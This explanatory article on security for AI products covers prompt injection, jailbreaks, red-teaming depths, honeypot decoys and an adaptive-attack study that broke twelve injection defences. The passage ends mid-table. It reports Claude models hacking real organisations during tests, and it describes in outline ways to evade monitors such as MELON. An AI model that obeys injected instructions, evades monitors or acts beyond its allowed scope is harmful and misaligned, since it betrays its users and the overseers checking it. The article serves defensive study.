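# Offence-oriented and defence-oriented security for AI products, and whether a defender gets only one chance

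## How AI-based products are attacked

An AI-based product is one whose behaviour depends on a trained model and the prompts, tools, data and software around it. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and automated help desks. Most now use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Many are also agents, meaning that software carries out what the model writes, by sending messages, running code or making payments. People attack these products to steal data, to turn the product against its user, or to get help that the developer meant to withhold. A company that sells such a product has to decide, based on how these attacks work, how much effort to put into attacking its own product to find weaknesses and how much into blocking attacks and limiting the damage.

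An office worker can ask an AI email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, find a contract among the company's files and send a reply. Researchers have built such assistants to study attacks on them. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which 839 participants wrote emails designed to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not requested.

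### The parts of an email assistant

An AI product is built around a model, which takes in one long run of text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most companies build on a model from one of a handful of developers rather than train their own, so a weakness in one model can turn up in many products. Anyone who can type to the assistant can try to reach abilities that the developer has trained the model not to use. An attacker who can tamper with the model before it reaches the product can do worse. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes attackers who slip text into a model's training data, or publish a doctored model for others to build on, to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off.

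The software places a system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, before everything the user types. The prompt might specify whose assistant the model is and forbid sending attachments outside the firm. An attacker can try to override the prompt or extract its text. The text may be a trade secret or may reveal the rules worth evading.

Retrieved data, meaning the emails and files that the software fetches and pastes into the model's input, gives an outsider a way in without an account, because anyone who knows the worker's address can send an email to the inbox. An email in the inbox does not always reach the model, though. In the harder levels of the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, a search program passed along only the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so a contestant first had to write an email that the search would pick.

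The assistant's tools are functions that the model can call, here a file search and a command to send mail. The model calls a tool by writing its name and the required details in a set format, and ordinary software then runs it. An attacker who controls what the model writes can therefore control the tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

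A safeguard is any measure that blocks or flags harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A common one is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmless and suspect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes two layers. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in some products a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. One safeguard in the email contest wrapped incoming messages in markers and told the model to follow no instructions between them. Another compared the model's internal activity before and after it took in the emails, for signs that it had drifted from the user's task. NIST warns that detectors built on language models can themselves be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

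The rest is ordinary software and accounts, such as the login page, the mail server and the code that displays the answer. A thief with the worker's password can read the mailbox without sending the model anything. Real attackers take whichever route is easiest, as Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) point out in *How Google Does It*, and may combine the two by breaking into an internal system to reach an AI component behind it.

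One documented attack passed through several of these parts. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, study a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract data with a single crafted email and no click by the user. The attack had to evade a classifier built to catch such emails and then get round the product's handling of links. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, places it among attacks that need three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An email assistant has all three by design. An outsider would gain little from fooling one that had no access to files and could not send mail. Fabian and Rosenblatt likewise report that, in Google's experience, the great majority of AI security problems appear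 only once a company has built the model into a product and given it the ability to act.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of attack work through the model's input text. People often call one by the other's name, as Willison (2024) complained.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user. If a user gets the email assistant to write a fraudulent letter from a bank, the harm falls on whoever receives the letter, and perhaps on the reputation of the company that sold the assistant. Anthropic notes that some jailbreaks release only minor misbehaviour, while others release a wide range of harmful output. A universal jailbreak, the extreme case, is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks.

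A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content an AI agent reads, which the agent obeys as if its user had given it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and compares the method to phishing. The user is usually the victim. For example, a worker asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one message contains text telling it to forward recent internal correspondence to an outside address, which it does. The worker has broken no rule and may not notice the attack.

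Attackers can use injected instructions for more than theft. NIST lists instructions that tie up an assistant with a long, pointless task, make it give false summaries, or make it send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's contacts, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm. Anthropic observes that a single text planted on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

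The terminology is not settled. NIST calls this attack *indirect* prompt injection. It uses *direct* prompt injection for a user typing instructions meant to override the system prompt, which is close to a jailbreak and probably explains some of the confusion. The techniques also overlap, since a malicious email can include wording that works as a jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking differ in the attacker's position, which affects how a company can respond. It can suspend the account of a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, but the sender of a malicious email may not have an account.

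### Threat models and levels of access

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what they want. Calling an assistant secure means little without one. A curious user, a criminal who can only send email, and an intruder already inside the mail server reach different parts of the product, and a safeguard that stops one may not stop the others. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI red team, a group authorised to attack the company's own systems, starts each exercise by defining the attacker and their capabilities and goals.

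The most settled terms in threat modelling describe what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and uses the same interface as any customer. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they require so little knowledge of the system. White-box attacks are mainly used to test how a system would hold up against a worst-case attacker.

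White-box methods, which require access to a model's internals, can help an attacker even when the target model is secret. The attacker can spend as long as they like studying an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. NIST notes that some attacks developed on an open-weight model also succeed against closed models that the attacker can reach only through a paid interface.

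The email contest shows how detailed a threat model can be. It assumed a grey-box attacker, who knew a lot about the defences but little about the particular installation. Abdelnabi and colleagues told contestants how each defence worked, what counted as success and how the assistant fetched its emails. After each submission, contestants learned which stages it had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty. They never saw the model's replies, the system prompt or the exact markers around the email text. The organisers also added a random ending to the name of the mail-sending tool so that nobody could guess it.

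Anthropic gives the simulated attackers in its prompt injection tests a different advantage. They practise directly on the test situations and get many attempts at each. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually does not know the details of the target, and each further attempt raises the chance of detection.

### Why a weakness in a model is not like a software bug

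Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites that paste whatever a visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types a fragment of a command instead of, say, a name, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

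David C argues that the resemblance to SQL injection is dangerous, because no equivalent of its fix exists for a language model. The system prompt, the worker's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all of it by predicting what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to some passages or mark others as data, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to use its privileges on their behalf. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

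Unlike ordinary software, an AI model can give different outputs for the same input. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in a reply can change the rest of it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, disguised as routine correspondence about staff records, that outside researchers had reported as an attack on ChatGPT. In testing with the same user request each time, it worked half the time, so an engineer who tried it once and saw nothing happen would have learned very little. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, list this variability among the reasons AI systems are harder to test than conventional ones, whose failures they describe as deterministic.

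The other difference is where the weakness lies. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the assistant does something forbidden when given the input *x*, then with a typical software bug *p*(*x*) is 1 for the inputs that trigger the bug and 0 for the rest, and a programmer can trace those inputs to a faulty line and correct it. With a model, *p*(*x*) may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it may be well above 0 for a huge, irregular set of inputs that nobody knows how to describe. Because the behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together, there is no single line to correct.

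Training is part of the reason. NIST cites research that traces jailbreaks to two sources. Sometimes a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, and an attacker words a request so that the model complies. In other cases, the refusal training doesn't cover everything the model can do. A model may understand a rare language or a simple cipher even though its developer gave it few or no examples of refusing requests written that way. Further training can lower *p*(*x*) over a broad range of inputs, but the developer remains unsure where the probability is still high. Blocking known phrases does less because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

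The software around the model still has ordinary bugs. Microsoft issued a fix for the Copilot flaw, and a company can change how its software handles links as it would change any other code. An email assistant therefore has weaknesses in both the model and the software around it, and an attack may need one of each.

### Tests and success rates

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. It is easy to repeat and can be used to compare successive versions of a product. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence and to earlier failures. Both sides had to adapt in the email contest. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked the attacks they had already received, along with close paraphrases, so contestants in the second phase had to find new ones.

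Because outcomes vary, testers report success as a rate, which they compute in two ways. The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The scenario-level success rate is the share of test situations in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic reports both for a test with 40 situations and 200 attempts at each. When every situation gets the same number of attempts, as in this test, the scenario-level rate is always at least as high as the attempt-level rate.

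Either figure also depends on what the testers count as a success. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the malicious email reached the model, escaped detection, and led the assistant to call the mail tool with exactly the right details. This measures the weakness of the whole product. They also recorded how often the model made that call regardless of whether a safeguard had caught the email, which measures the weakness of the model itself.

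## What the two security postures are

A company's security posture is its overall way of dealing with attacks. An offence-oriented company finds its product's weaknesses mainly through authorised attacks on it. A defence-oriented company spends mainly on preventing attacks, detecting them, containing the damage and recovering. Few companies do only one, so the terms describe where a company puts most of its money and staff time.

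### Question, evidence and success

In a table comparing the two approaches, Harguess and Ward give the attacker's question as "How can I break in?" and the defender's as "How can we prevent damage?" A tester who gets an email assistant to forward a contract to a stranger can report the email that caused this, the log of what the assistant sent and the number of attempts. This evidence proves that the weakness exists and shows how it could harm the company, but not how many other weaknesses remain.

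Defenders collect different evidence, such as how many attacks the safeguards blocked, how many harmless requests they blocked by mistake, and how long an intruder was inside before anyone noticed. Some of this evidence doesn't require an attack. For example, an engineer can show from the settings that the assistant has no access to the payroll folder.

Harguess and Ward consider a red team successful when it demonstrates a serious problem before a real adversary finds it, and defenders successful when they detect or block an attack. The standard for defenders is too narrow. If a malicious email fools the assistant and nobody notices, but the assistant cannot send anything out, the attacker has stolen nothing and the company's design has worked.

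The table also calls defence "reactive" and offence "proactive", which doesn't fit the work Harguess and Ward describe. Their defenders secure the training data and require authentication for access to the model before any attack occurs. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) defines one branch of defence, active defence, as a proactive strategy of misleading or disrupting an attacker. Offensive testing can also be reactive, as when a company checks its product against an attack it has just read about.

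Other rows of the table don't clearly separate offence from defence either. The table lists scanners as an offensive tool and scanning as a defensive testing method. It also gives offence a high tolerance for risk, although Harguess and Ward say elsewhere that penetration testers usually work on a copy of the system to avoid corrupting a live model or exposing users' data.

### Three depths of offensive work

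Harguess and Ward arrange offensive work by depth, following a model that Vest and Tubberville devised for red teams in general.

A vulnerability assessment, the shallowest level, looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. The assessors begin with an inventory, which for the email assistant would list the model and its version, the software libraries, the mailboxes and files the assistant can read, and the tools it can call. They compare this inventory with public catalogues of attacks, run automated scans, review the settings and write a report that rates each problem. They might find an outdated library and a mail tool that accepts any address, but they would not learn whether an outsider could combine the two to steal a contract.

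In a penetration test, testers try to exploit weaknesses within a scope they have agreed with the company. They might receive a copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox and send it crafted emails to see whether it calls the mail tool. They would not normally test the office or its staff. An attack can partly succeed, and the testers then have to judge how much that matters in the product. In one test that Harguess and Ward describe, a language model refused some requests for help with crimes, then partly answered reworded versions. The email contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran resembles a very large penetration test, because contestants attacked a simulated assistant by a single route and under published rules.

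A full red-team exercise imitates a real attacker with a goal, such as getting hold of the contract. The red team often works in secret and may use any technique a real attacker might try, within agreed legal and ethical limits. It studies the target from public documents, then gains access to the model or trains a substitute that behaves like it. The team develops an attack on that model, launches it against the product and measures the effect. The attack on the email assistant might start with a malicious message, or with a phone call that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The final report includes the moments when the defenders could have noticed something but did not, so the exercise tests them as well as the product.

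### Four defensive jobs

Prevention begins before the product has any users. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in emails, screen its inputs with a classifier and require a second login step for the worker's account. They can also make the mail tool reject addresses outside the firm, so an injected instruction to email a stranger fails even if the model follows it.

Detection depends on records. If the software logs every tool call, it can alert staff when the assistant attaches a file to a message that the user never requested. In an example from Harguess and Ward, defenders log and limit queries to a model and watch for patterns that suggest someone is probing it.

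Containment limits what an attacker gains from a successful attack. If the assistant can open only the files its user has selected for the task, a hijacked assistant exposes only those files. Engineers have to build in these limits long before an attack happens.

Harguess and Ward give recovery the least attention, mentioning redundancy, patches and routine updates. After an attack on the email assistant, staff would have to cancel any passwords the attacker might hold, remove the malicious email from every inbox so that no assistant reads it again, work out which files left the company, and tell the people affected. They would also have to fix the weakness before switching the mail tool back on, though none of these steps would restore the confidentiality of a contract that a stranger had already read.

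### How findings reach the people who can use them

Harguess and Ward describe how teams exchange findings using the build-attack-defend triangle, which they take from the security writer Daniel Miessler. Developers, the yellow team, build the product. The red team attacks it and the blue team defends it.

Suppose the red team finds that an email disguised as a note from the personnel department gets the assistant to send out employees' home addresses. The red team tells the developers, who change the mail tool, and the defenders, who write an alert for that kind of message. Harguess and Ward call these the orange and purple flows, after the colours you get by mixing those of the two teams involved. In the green flow, developers keep the defenders informed about the product. If they add a calendar tool, they explain what normal use looks like so that the defenders can monitor it.

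All three flows end with the developers or the defenders. A flow from the defenders to the red team would also be useful, because the red team could learn from logs of real attacks what to imitate.

The triangle also assumes that all three teams work together. But the firm selling the assistant probably didn't train the model, and may have to report a weakness in it to another company. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets out how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic aims to have a person review each report, to suggest a fix where it can, and to send reports no faster than the software's maintainers can handle.

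### Attacks that are not tests

People also use the word "offensive" for activities that share a red team's techniques but lie outside the offence-oriented posture.

Hacking back means breaking into an intruder's computers, for example to delete stolen files or knock the machines offline. A company can authorise attacks on its own product but not on someone else's machine. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no exception for victims who strike back.

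In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). A red team could use the tool in much the same way, but its targets would have agreed to the attack and would receive a report.

A company that sells AI attack tools supplies the technique and leaves customers responsible for having permission to use it. The same is true of developers who give such tools away. ARTEX, a program in which several AI agents carry out an attack together, came out as open-source software in July 2026. By late August, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), both spies and attackers seeking money were using it. An authorised tester could use it too. Selling attack tools doesn't make a company offence-oriented in the sense used here,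 since the company may never have tested its own products.

### Bug bounties and automated attackers

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses in a company's systems. The company doesn't choose the attackers, and it pays only for results. A bounty is still offence-oriented work, because the company has agreed in advance to be attacked to learn where it is weak.

That agreement has limits. The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 require a working demonstration of each weakness, but participants may exploit it only as far as they need to prove it. They must also label their web requests with their account name, which presumably helps the company tell them from criminals.

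Those rules don't cover jailbreaks, but Anthropic has a separate scheme for them. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks that would defeat classifiers the company had not yet deployed. Participants in the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so someone outside the program could lose their account over a jailbreak that could earn a participant a reward.

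An automated attacker used in training is harder to classify. The developer runs a program that writes attacks against a model, then adjusts the model to resist them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* describes a similar method on a small scale. In 2024 Fairbanks and Serra showed that a language model could reword phishing emails to get past filters, then recovered the lost accuracy by improving the detector's prompt. Training against automated attacks uses a red team's technique, but the developer wants a more resistant product and may never read the individual attacks, so spending on it counts as prevention. If engineers also study the successful attacks to learn where the product is weak, the program counts as offensive testing too.

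### Decoys for an attacker's AI agent

An attacker's AI agent, like an email assistant, may obey instructions in text it reads, and defenders have begun to exploit this. They build on the honeypot, a decoy system with no real use, which makes anyone who accesses it suspect. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini and colleagues introduced Mantis, which hides prompt injections in decoy services to disrupt an attacking agent. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), Reworr and Volkov proposed a similar honeypot at about the same time, but used the injections to make agents reveal themselves.

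Later systems deceive the attacking agent for longer. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight penetration-testing agents against a web application with a decoy beside it that adapted its false responses to what each agent did. The agents' success rate against the real application fell from 95.8% with no defence to 79.2% with the decoy.

Other experiments had more encouraging results, though on different measures. In *AgentSnare* (2026), agents running on four models made 724 valid attempts at their task, and 648 of those attempts (89.5%) relied on evidence from the decoy. That figure measures how often the decoy misled the agents, but not how well it protected the real target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a language model reads an application's source code and plans a honeypot from it. Once a visitor is identified as an attacker, software diverts all of that visitor's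 later requests to an isolated copy of the application. When ARTEX attacked, it compromised none of the real targets.

It is often unclear how much the deception contributes to a defence's success. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare a deceptive defence with one that has the same weaknesses fixed but no decoys.

Decoys may also lose their effect. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that Mantis's effectiveness depends largely on whether attackers can modify their models to avoid prompt injection, and developers increasingly train models to resist it. Agents can also learn to recognise honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* cites a penetration-testing agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when it did not. However, researchers have seen agents act on traps that they said they had recognised. The defence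 in *Optional Traps* uses ordinary fake files and a canary credential, with no hidden instructions. The credential is a login that no legitimate user has, so any attempt to use it reveals the attacker.

A decoy on the company's own server belongs to the defence-oriented posture, even if it contains a prompt injection, because its purpose is to detect and contain an attacker. The active mode of Mantis goes further by leading the attacker's agent to compromise the attacker's own machine, which is hacking back through text. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers sending code or commands that intentionally damage a computer, so the defender may be liable even though the agent fetched the text and ran the command itself. The damaged machine might also belong to someone else, since intruders often work through computers they have hijacked.

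Some decoys collect credentials, which raises a similar problem. In 18.8% of runs, AgentTrap got the agent to give up the attacker's API key, which a program uses to log in to an online service. A defender who reports the key to the company running that service is still defending, but one who logs in with it has entered someone else's account without permission.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

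In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. Chowdhary reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, not through Anthropic's model. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026).

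Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said that Cathedral could not reach customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. If so, Anthropic's defences failed to prevent the intrusion but partly detected and contained it.

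The two companies disagreed about how Cathedral had conducted the work. Chowdhary describes it as a test under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers examine its systems and report what they find. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic complained that Cathedral had not disclosed all its testing. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the findings' implications for national security. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

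Anthropic's published rules don't settle whether Cathedral had permission for everything it did. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, even one under an Anthropic web address. If that exclusion still applied in October 2026, the suppliers' systems were out of bounds. The bounty rules of May 2026 permit tests of "Anthropic's systems" without mentioning suppliers, so it is arguable whether they cover an account that Anthropic holds on a supplier's software. Both documents tell researchers to avoid reading communications and to exploit a weakness only as far as needed to prove it. Both also let Anthropic, the target of the attack, decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and therefore whether the researcher had permission.

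In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had hacked real organisations during its own tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environments online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic meant only to evaluate its models, but the organisations they broke into had not agreed to take part.

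A hired red team, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service could all have sent agents through the same business software by the same steps, so an observer could not have told from the technique which kind of activity this was. Activity is security work rather than intrusion if the owner of each system has permitted it. The two postures within security work differ in purpose. A company may plant a prompt injection in a test email to find out whether its own assistant is weak, or in a decoy to stop someone else's agent.

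## The argument for testing as an attacker would

Static tests are cheap, but many security researchers think they reveal very little about a product such as an email assistant, and that the company should have people or programs attack it adaptively. In outline, their argument is:

1. The defender commits to a design before the attacker acts.
2. The attacker can study that design and adapt to it.
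3. The product is therefore only as secure as it is against the strongest attack that a plausible attacker could make.
4. A fixed list of old attacks does not contain that attack.
5. So a company should put a product through adaptive attack before releasing it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for testing as an attacker would, and they test twelve published defences this way. Several of these researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell AI products.

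### The order of play

A company trains or buys a model, writes the system prompt, chooses safeguards and releases the product. The attacker doesn't have to choose an email to send until after the release. In this kind of contest, seeing the other side's move before making your own can only help.

Let *s*(*d*, *a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds against defence *d*. An attacker who knows *d* picks the attack with the highest *s*(*d*, *a*), so the best the company can do is choose the *d* for which that maximum is lowest. A static test looks only at a list *L* of attacks that people wrote before *d* existed. Because *L* is a small part of the set of all possible attacks,

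max over *a* in *L* of *s*(*d*, *a*) ≤ max over all *a* of *s*(*d*, *a*).

The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap. But the gap tends to grow if engineers could see *L* when they built *d*, because they will have lowered exactly the values that the test measures. In effect, a static test reverses the order of play, so that the attacks come first and the defender responds to them.

The claim that the defender commits first needs some qualification. A company that runs its product on its own servers can change a safeguard the same evening as an attack. The change won't undo the theft of a contract, but it will make the attacker adapt again.

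### What the attacker knows

The assumption that attackers know the design comes from the study of ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". An army that loses a key can replace it quickly, but replacing every cipher machine could take years.

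Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers. It holds that a design is fragile if it depends on attackers' ignorance, not that every attacker will know everything. Attackers have plenty of ways to learn about AI products. Researchers publish their defences, often with the code, and anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial assistant and experiment on their own account.

An AI product may have something that works like a key, such as the random ending of the mail tool's name in the email contest, which the organisers could have changed at any time. Hiding how a defence works gives weaker protection. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside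 text, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows about the second run can write an injection that stays inactive during it.

An automated attack on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 76% of cases with no knowledge of MELON and in 95% with full knowledge. Keeping MELON secret therefore gave some protection, but most attacks still succeeded.

### The broken defences of image classifiers

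Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on typical inputs. An attacker can deliberately look for inputs on which the model fails, so a good average is little evidence that the model is secure. Researchers on image classifiers learned this from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them.

Many researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples and reported good results, but others then broke those defences, usually with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. A detector that caught existing adversarial examples often failed once the attacker looked for an image that would fool both the classifier and the detector. Papers in 2018 and 2020 showed how to break more defences, including some from leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and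 Tramèr, two of the researchers who broke many of these defences, draw on this history to claim that testing against a fixed list of attacks is misleading.

One kind of defence did hold up to a meaningful degree. The developer acted as an adaptive attacker during training and, at every step, used the current version of the classifier to search for new harmful alterations to the images. This protected only against the kinds of alteration included in the search, but it worked better than training on a stock of altered images prepared in advance, which gave little lasting protection.

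The comparison with language models is imperfect. For images, a short program can find strong attacks more reliably than a person can. For language models, skilled people working by trial and error often do better than programs, because text is harder to search. It changes in whole words or characters, and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on the model. One well-known program for attacking language models runs 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of only 20 tokens.

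Testers of language models have no standard attack that is both quick to run and trustworthy. According to Nasr and colleagues, most testers use old lists of attacks or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power, without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier. The failures of image defences don't prove that defences for language models will fail too, so they tried to break some language model defences.

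### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores the system's response to each, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. In the first, they used the target model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. In the second, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. In the third, a language model rewrote earlier attempts in a search of up to 800 queries, and in the fourth, they relied on people.

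A search that uses only whether each attempt succeeded cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure, so a second language model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 and commented on it. But attackers can exploit flawed scoring. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence's strength. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

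The twelve defences belong to four families. One family, the prompting defences, changes the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that request. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences. The adaptive search raised the rates to 95% or more on three of the four models tested. The third prompting defence, RPO, adds a prompt that its designers tuned against known jailbreaks. The trained attacker succeeded against it in 98% of attacks.

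Another kind of defence trains the model itself on examples of attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, but the adaptive search raised that to 96%. The trained attacker succeeded in every case against two more defences of this kind, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, often by imitating messages from the system's operator.

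Four of the defences are classifiers used as filters. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notices, so a filter can hardly block them without also blocking real notices.

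MELON and Data Sentinel belong to the last family, which relies on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it is presumably following instructions in the text instead. The trained attacker avoided detection and got the protected model to do the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

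Most of these defences had come with reported success rates near zero, but their designers had used different models and tests, so the twelve results don't form a league table. A fairer comparison comes from the defences that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo with the same underlying models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
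|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence against static tests. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a company that used this test would have given a perfect score to any safeguard it added, including one that did nothing. The adaptive search at least gave different results for different defences.

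Some of the results are less bleak. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, yet Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The drop may be partly luck, since the search ran once per situation and its results vary from run to run. The researchers expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard also showed resistance, but the agent completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks with it.

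The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because attacks on them would have been certain to fail in most of the test situations. Their results therefore apply to defences that try to make a model resist or recognise malicious text. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

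### People against an automated search

The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They attempted prompt injections and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Shorter successful injections scored better, which gave participants a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

The contestants and the automated search both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded against each combination, while the search succeeded against 69% of them. This compares one run of a program with up to 500 people. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded against 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so the program was already comparable to a determined individual.

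Most human attempts failed, but the crowd still broke MELON. Between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions against it succeeded, depending on the model, so someone who read only those rates might think it had held up well.

A tester who relied on the program alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses that human testers found. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend using both the program and human testers, and giving the human testers full details of the defences.

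### Frontier models in 2026

The defences in that study were mostly research prototypes, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with a toolkit called HackAgent. An open-weight model without safety training wrote jailbreaks for 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from fraud to malware, so no human expert was needed.

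HackAgent attacked in four ways. Static tricks disguised a request in a fixed way, for instance by encoding it or splitting it into pieces. A persuasion attack reworded each request once, for example by appealing to authority, without using the target's reply. The other two attacks were adaptive. One rewrote a single prompt after each refusal, and the other explored a tree of prompts and dropped the weak branches.

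In the June 2026 version, a panel of three AI judges confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Franco's later revision used five judges and required four to agree, which reduced the counts to 1,315 and 620. It also added a newer model, Fable 5.1, on which only the tree search and the persuasion attack were run. The revised results were:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
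|---|---|---|---|
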